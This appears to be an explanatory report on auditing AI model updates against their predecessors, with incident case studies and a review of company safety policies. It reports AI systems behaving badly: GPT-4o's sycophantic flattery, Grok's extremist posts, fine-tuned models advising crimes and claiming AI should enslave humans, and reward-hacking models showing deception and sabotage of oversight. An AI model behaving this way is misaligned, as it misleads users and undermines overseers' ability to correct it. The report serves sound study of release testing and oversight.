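# Comparing an updated AI model with its predecessor before release, and deciding which updates need it

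## How a deployed AI model is changed, and what a release gate does

A comparative audit is a structured comparison of an updated AI model with its predecessor, the deployed version it would replace. The developer or an outside party can carry it out. Its main purpose is to find regressions, which are things the predecessor did acceptably and the new version does worse. If a bad result can hold up the release, the comparison is part of a release gate, a check that an update must pass before it reaches users. The term "comparative audit" has no fixed official meaning, and a proposal, company policy or law may require a comparison, permit one, or require only a report.

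AI companies usually keep changing a model after they release it. According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by the civil-society group The Future Society, leading providers released a handful of new foundation models in 2024 and hundreds of updates to them. Other businesses had already built products on those models. The article describes a hypothetical health company whose mental-health assistant starts to echo patients' wishes after a routine update. This scenario resembles the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

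### The layers of a deployed system

What a user calls "the model" is a stack of software built around the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. When someone sends a message, the product adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. A router may choose which of several models will answer. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the request and often the reply. A retrieval component may fetch documents, and tools let the model search the web or run code. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to this stack into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computing spent on each answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

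Developers change weights mainly through post-training, the training that follows the main run. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on examples of the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Post-training can change a model a great deal without making it larger. In July 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek upgraded its V4-Flash model by redoing only the post-training, keeping the architecture and size the same. In its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek reports benchmark results for the new version "far exceeding" those of the preview of its V4-Pro model. The upgrade also illustrates the surface layer, since it applied to the API but not to DeepSeek's app or website.

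Quantization also changes the weights, but only to save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which makes the model about a quarter of the size and nearly as capable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether such copies still refuse the same requests. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals) at full precision and with 34.8% at 4 bits. It had become more cautious in general, since it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. It continued with harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. A third model showed no significant change. These are small models, and the largest ones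 may behave differently. Neither the number of bits nor the usual measure of lost capability predicted which copies would shift, and Kaya concludes that "each build has to be compared with its original".

Changes outside the weights can be just as visible to users. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days, according to its account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

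Developers also change the filters around a model. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules, built new training data from them and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. After the update, Fable 5 itself answered many users' questions about their lab results that Opus 5 would have answered the week before.

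That case also shows how the layers interact, because the classifier doubles as a router. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A change to what the system retrieves can therefore alter which model replies. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) treats this modularity as a benefit because engineers can add a tool, refresh a search index or tighten a filter without retraining anything. However, a router that saves money by sending requests to cheaper models loses accuracy whenever it misroutes one. For a safety reviewer, modularity also means that the product can change while the weights stay the same.

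### Snapshots and aliases

A tester comparing two versions has to know which versions they are, and product names don't reliably identify them. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a stable name that can point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *chat-latest* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", whereas the alias `chat-latest` points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind that alias on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google offers a similar "latest" alias for its Gemini models and promises two weeks' notice by email before each change.

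From May 2024 to December 2025, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the alias `deepseek-chat`, and software developers could keep calling it without changing their code.

| Date | Release behind `deepseek-chat` | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on an instruction-following test up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Win rate against an early GPT-4 up from 41.6% to 68.3% |
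| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on a mathematics test up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, no scores in the entry |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on a competition mathematics test up from 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
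| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No scores in the entry |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No scores in the entry |

Some of these releases were repairs and others were new models. Only a week separated V3.1-Terminus from V3.2-Exp. None of the ten entries mentions anything the new release did worse. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at V4-Flash and announced that it would shut it down in July.

In their survey of what companies disclose, Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. DeepSeek published both, so these updates were not silent, though a customer who did not read the changelog would have noticed only that the answers were different.

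Parts of a deployed system can change even when the model snapshot does not. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not changing the weights behind a model ID. This includes `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which is a snapshot even though its name has no date, while the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word can still change, though Anthropic expects the effects to be minor. Such changes can matter more for some uses. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A useful record of a comparison therefore has to name the prompt, filters and settings as well as the snapshot.

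### The five steps of a gate

No standard specifies how a release gate must work, and the published designs come from quite different settings, but most fit the same five steps: someone proposes an update, a trigger rule determines whether it needs a comparison, the developer compares it with its predecessor, someone decides whether to release it, and the release goes out in stages so that it can be rolled back.

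**Proposal.** The team states what it wants to change and which version the change would replace. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an experiment in repeatedly retraining a small model, each release has a manifest, a file that records its parent version, training data, settings and test results. Only a candidate trained from the current version may replace it. The system also blocks any move of the public alias if the alias no longer points to the version that the gate measured against. This guards against comparing a candidate with a predecessor that has already been replaced, an easy mistake when a company prepares several updates at once.

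A **trigger** is the stated condition that sends an update to review, and a material update is one that meets it. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* suggests a full risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or reach new platforms, and a simplified one, or none, for minor improvements. That line is hard to draw. After analysing 143 changelogs from five developers, the same researchers judged that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, so a trigger that caught every such update would send most updates to full review. Updates already receive very different treatment. The image fix to GPT-6 Sol and Luna got a short changelog entry. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published a safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an October update of the same two models, with sections on jailbreaks, mental health and deception.

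**Comparison.** The tester gives both versions the same inputs under the same conditions and looks for differences. Software engineers have long done this and call it regression testing. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of the software Alibaba uses to run its language models, describes comparisons with fixed requests, sampling settings, reference outputs and tolerances. They also cover every existing configuration that depends on the changed part, because a repair made for one model can break another. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) applies the idea to filters that detect attacks on language models. Engineers run the new filter and the current one on a curated set of prompts, and specialists study the cases where their results differ.

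**Decision.** The simplest gates apply a fixed numerical rule. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, a candidate must pass four checks to be released. One is a retention check, which requires that accuracy on the test suites of all earlier releases fall by no more than 0.05. Large products usually need judgement as well, and judgement can fail even when the comparison has worked. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in Claude Code, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, but users disliked it, and after about five weeks the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

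**Staged release.** Test prompts never cover everything that real users do, so a careful developer releases an update to users gradually. In shadow mode, a new filter runs on live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* uses shadow results to decide whether to promote a filter, a process that takes from several days to weeks. Alibaba's engineers give a candidate a limited rollout and compare its error rates, abnormal outputs and speed with the current version's. After its troubles in the spring, Anthropic promised "soak periods" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, keeping the change in limited use long enough for problems to surface.

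A developer can often reverse an update just by pointing the alias back at the parent version, but only while the parent is still running. When DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September 2026, it routed the old name to V4.1-Flash, and customers who preferred the earlier model could no longer choose it on DeepSeek's API.

Customers can run their own gate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that a business write down the behaviour its application needs, test each new version from its provider in several categories of risk, and adopt the version only if it meets a set threshold in every category. The paper's premise is that providers publish no specification of behaviour for customers to test against. Customers also need access to both versions for long enough to test them, which they don't get if the provider switches an alias to the new version without notice.

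### Absolute and comparative tests

An absolute test checks whether a model is below a fixed limit, the level at which the developer considers it dangerous, while a comparative test checks whether it is worse than its predecessor, the model people have now.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 dangerous requests. It won't release any model that helps with more than 50 of them, or any update that helps with over 10 more than its predecessor did. The current version helps with 8, and a new version, tuned to be friendlier, helps with 31. The new version is within the absolute limit, but it fails the comparison because it helps with 23 more requests than its predecessor. A company that checked only the absolute limit would not have investigated the increase.

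Suppose the company rejects that version and makes a series of smaller changes instead. The count goes from 8 to 18, then to 28, 38, 48 and 58. Each update stays within the allowance of 10 and so passes the comparative test, but the fifth fails the absolute test.

An update can also fail the absolute test while improving on its predecessor. For example, after outsiders discover a new jailbreak, the live model might score 70 on a retest and the update 55, where lower is better. A pass-or-fail gate handles this case badly because it would block the update and leave the public with the worse model. It may be better to release the update at once and keep working on the problem, or to withdraw both models.

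Developers have a practical reason to combine the two kinds of test, because a full assessment against danger thresholds takes a lot of work and a comparison can show whether the last one still holds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar idea for "safely derived" models. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes extending it to updates, so that a developer need not restart the assessment from scratch if an update neither adds capabilities nor weakens safeguards. The series from 8 to 58 shows the weakness of this shortcut. Every step looked harmless compared with the one before it, and only a comparison with the last fully assessed version would have revealed the rise before it reached the limit.

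## Updates that went wrong after passing the tests they were given

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

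Updates of this kind combine many small changes to post-training. OpenAI tests the changes separately, then merges them into one model and evaluates it for launch. The April update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Reinforcement learning scores an answer by a weighted combination of reward signals, so a new signal can dilute the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

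The merged model then went through four kinds of checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more for tracking progress than for stopping releases.
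- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

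OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experienced people. It went with the test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI compared the update with its predecessor in an A/B test, but the test measured what users liked, and the training had used the same kind of signal as a reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A tester could have given both versions the same messages, for example from someone hoping for approval of a reckless plan, and counted how often each version endorsed what it should have questioned.

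Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to test a model early, and release notes that list known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

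### Grok's prompt changes

The two Grok incidents of 2025 had a different cause. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts that mention it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised safeguards to stop employees changing Grok without a review.

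Less than two months later, a change to another part of the system had worse results. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot, which added an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what difference each one made. It concluded that three instructions had together led Grok to echo extremist views already in the thread. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

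The underlying language model had not changed. xAI said that it normally tests a new model twice, first alone and then connected to Grok's prompt and tools, using a range of X personas. It did not say whether the upstream code change had gone through either test. The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because xAI had edited Grok's public instructions only days earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes the added line, which told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The evidence that the old instructions were responsible is xAI's own account of its ablations.

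### Faults in the software around the model

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users, although Anthropic had not tried to change how the model behaved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software that runs the model.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, increased the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely to stay there.

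On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. New code for choosing each word also exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

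Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small "canary" deployments, but none of these caught the bugs in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which made the damage harder to detect in evaluations. The compiler fault appeared intermittently, depending on unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual complaints. It has since built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

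Claude Code had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had tested the instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's replies internally for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found the 3% drop. Anthropic had released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing the product before and after that day would not have separated the effects of the two changes. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

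Another of that spring's faults was an ordinary programming error. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

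### Why small training changes can have wide effects

A language model uses the same weights for every conversation, so training it for one purpose can change its answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to the training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

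OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit by using some of the model's own answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, and it had the same habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

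More serious evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. When they then asked questions unrelated to code, the answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

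The researchers had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. This is the widely quoted figure, but the researchers had picked those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered, not just the further training.

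In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and found that it extends well beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Advice with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, even though subtle errors are harder to catch by reading through the training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini.

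Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call persona features. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity down into millions of features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. When they increased it artificially in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they reduced it in a misaligned model, the bad behaviour decreased. On this account, the model already has some representation of a malicious character, and training on bad answers strengthens it in all contexts. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

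Other researchers disagree about how general and robust the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with a secure-code control for each, running each experiment with two random seeds. Only two of the 12 became clearly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more did so with one seed. The effect did recur in GPT-4o. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

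Researchers also disagree about what kind of training data causes misalignment. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the standard of evidence in this field, reports training a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, a rate similar to the 4% found in an earlier experiment with malicious code. The result could mean that harmless data can cause real misalignment, or that the usual measure also picks up milder kinds of drift. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misaligned behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that part of it may come from these artefacts and from the choice of evaluation.

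Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to a comparative audit, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tested each fine-tuned model and its starting model on the same 3,202 prompts and scored eight behaviours separately. They left out prompts from the field of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. Across eight models and 13 datasets, some fine-tuned models had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but differed a lot in which behaviours had got worse. A release gate that used only the overall rate would have treated them as equivalent.

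It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary updates. No company would deliberately train its product on thousands of insecure programs, but bad examples can get into a dataset by accident, and a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight. With data written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

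### Which failures a comparison would have caught

Only some of these cases support comparing versions before release, while others support access controls or monitoring after release.

| Failure | Would a comparison before release have caught it? | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Probably | Prompts that invite flattery, and the power to block the launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | A technical barrier to unreviewed prompt changes |
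| Grok, July 2025 | Probably | A test of the complete prompt on hostile threads |
| Claude routing error | Unlikely | Continuous tests on live servers |
| Claude word-selection faults | Possibly | Repeated tests on every type of chip and configuration |
| Claude Code length limit | Yes | The broader evaluations that Anthropic ran later |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Only with a lucky choice of test | Sessions resumed after an hour |
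| Goblins | Yes | Word counts for successive versions |

The Claude Code length limit is the only case in which an actual test has been shown to catch the fault, because a broader set of evaluations did find the drop. The July Grok incident comes close. After removing the old instructions, xAI checked the repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the fault, and the same simulation could in principle have exposed it beforehand. The other cases rely on hindsight, since it is easy to design a test for flattery or talk of goblins once everyone knows the model does it. Hindsight is less of a problem for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a risk and only lacked the test. It is more of a problem for the goblins, which nobody would have listed as a danger. Finding such changes requires methods that do not depend on knowing what to look for.

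Even the right test would probably have missed the routing error. If Anthropic had run 500 test conversations through its live system when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, about four would have been misrouted. Some of those four might have looked normal, since Claude often recovers from mistakes, and nobody could have told such a small difference from chance. If the engineers had instead tested a separate copy of the model, the bug would not have affected any of the 500 conversations.

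Small samples can also hide emergent misalignment. If a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, a tester who asks eight questions once each has about a 61% chance of seeing none. With 48 questions, that chance falls to about 5%. These figures assume that every question is equally likely to bring out the behaviour, but the gap between the 6% and 20% results shows that some questions do so more often than others. Repeating questions helps only if some of them can bring out the behaviour.

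### How often updates fail

A few famous cases are very weak evidence of how often updates go wrong. Companies release hundreds of updates a year, and people remember the conspicuous failures, such as a model praising Hitler. The closest figure to a total in these accounts is OpenAI's statement that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the withdrawn version is one of the five, the failure rate was one in five. Even if those five were a random sample of all major updates, which they are not, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

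The number of failures is also uncertain, and probably an undercount. Outsiders know about these cases because users noticed them and the companies then chose to explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests and never grew might have gone unnoticed, or users might have complained about it without anyone finding the cause.

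The cases are better evidence of how updates fail than of how often they fail. They show that an update can pass a serious set of tests and still be worse in a way that matters to users, which one good example is enough to establish. They don't show how many good updates a stricter gate would have delayed. OpenAI's testers felt that the April model was slightly off, and they were right. But OpenAI did not report how often testers have felt the same about updates that caused no trouble, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease next time.

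## How AI companies' own policies decide which updates need review

Companies that release hundreds of updates a year can't give each one a full risk assessment, so they need a rule for choosing. The most detailed public rules are in the companies' frontier safety policies, which explain how they will manage the risk that their most capable models contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. Most of these policies use a capability trigger, where a large enough gain in what the model can do leads to a review. How strict the trigger is depends heavily on the baseline, which is the model or models the company compares the new one with.

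### Anthropic's triggers since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for the company to evaluate its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both produces a fourfold increase. A developer can estimate it largely from training records, before knowing what the new model can do.

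Effective compute is a poor measure of the gains from post-training, which can add skills with relatively little computation. Anthropic therefore also required itself to test again after every three months of such improvements. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by a few days and found that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

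Version 2.0 also introduced the phrase "notably more capable" for a model that needed a comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if automated tests in risky fields showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last model to have had such an assessment, or if six months of post-training had accumulated since then. Because the baseline was the last fully assessed model, several small updates could together trigger a review.

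Anthropic set the next trigger when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. When it published the first of these reports, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it said the assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, like comparing them with the last fully assessed model, captures gains that accumulate over many small updates. However, whether a model is "clearly exceeding" the baseline is a matter of judgement, unlike a multiple of compute.

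Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In earlier versions it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. It also promises regular Risk Reports covering all its models together. For updates, the trigger used to start an assessment that could delay a release, but now it requires Anthropic to publish an analysis.

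### The current version

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has deployed publicly. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.
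- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Neither rule gives a numerical threshold for "significantly." The rule for public models is about capability, while the rule for internal models is about risk. As worded, only the internal rule could cover an update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable, and only if Anthropic judged the extra risk large enough.

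The baseline includes every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and Anthropic issues one with each model release. If Anthropic released a series of small updates and published a brief analysis of each, the baseline would rise with every release and the trigger might never be met. Without those analyses, the baseline would stay the same and the gains would add up until they met the trigger. The regular Risk Reports reduce this problem because they have to cover all public models, however small the steps between them, but readers would still have to wait up to six months for the next one.

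Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets either description. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, interprets the wording and approves the relevant deployment decisions. The chief executive and this officer have the final say on each Risk Report, which then goes to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other companies already create. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

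The internal rule concerns models that the public may never use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it described as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily, alongside Claude Mythos 5, for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month covers both Model 2 and Mythos 5. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered Model 2. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination after staff start using the model.

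Anthropic applies a looser rule to changes in the software around a model. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep following that description or to record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. So if Anthropic rewrites a safety filter, it may publicly explain the change months after the new filter goes live.

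### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two policies that apply to updates. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, addresses the most serious risks. Its first version, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, a stricter threshold than Anthropic's fourfold increase. The second version, from April 2025, instead lists the kinds of deployment it covers. These include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, even if only staff use them. The framework also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply.

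The last two items matter most for updates, but they don't cover an ordinary update that improves the model about as much as expected. If a covered model reaches the "High" level in a category of risk, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

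In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It deals with updates mainly through a document called the Model Report, which records the risk assessment and the safeguards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will complete a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

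- further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities;
- new uses of the model, or new connections between it and OpenAI's other systems, materially increase risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

These grounds are broader than Anthropic's trigger for public models, because the second and third can apply when the model has not changed. This matters because a risk estimate can become out of date without a jump in capability. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

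Every six months, regardless of what happens in between, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The framework sets no new deadline for the report if the planned release is late.

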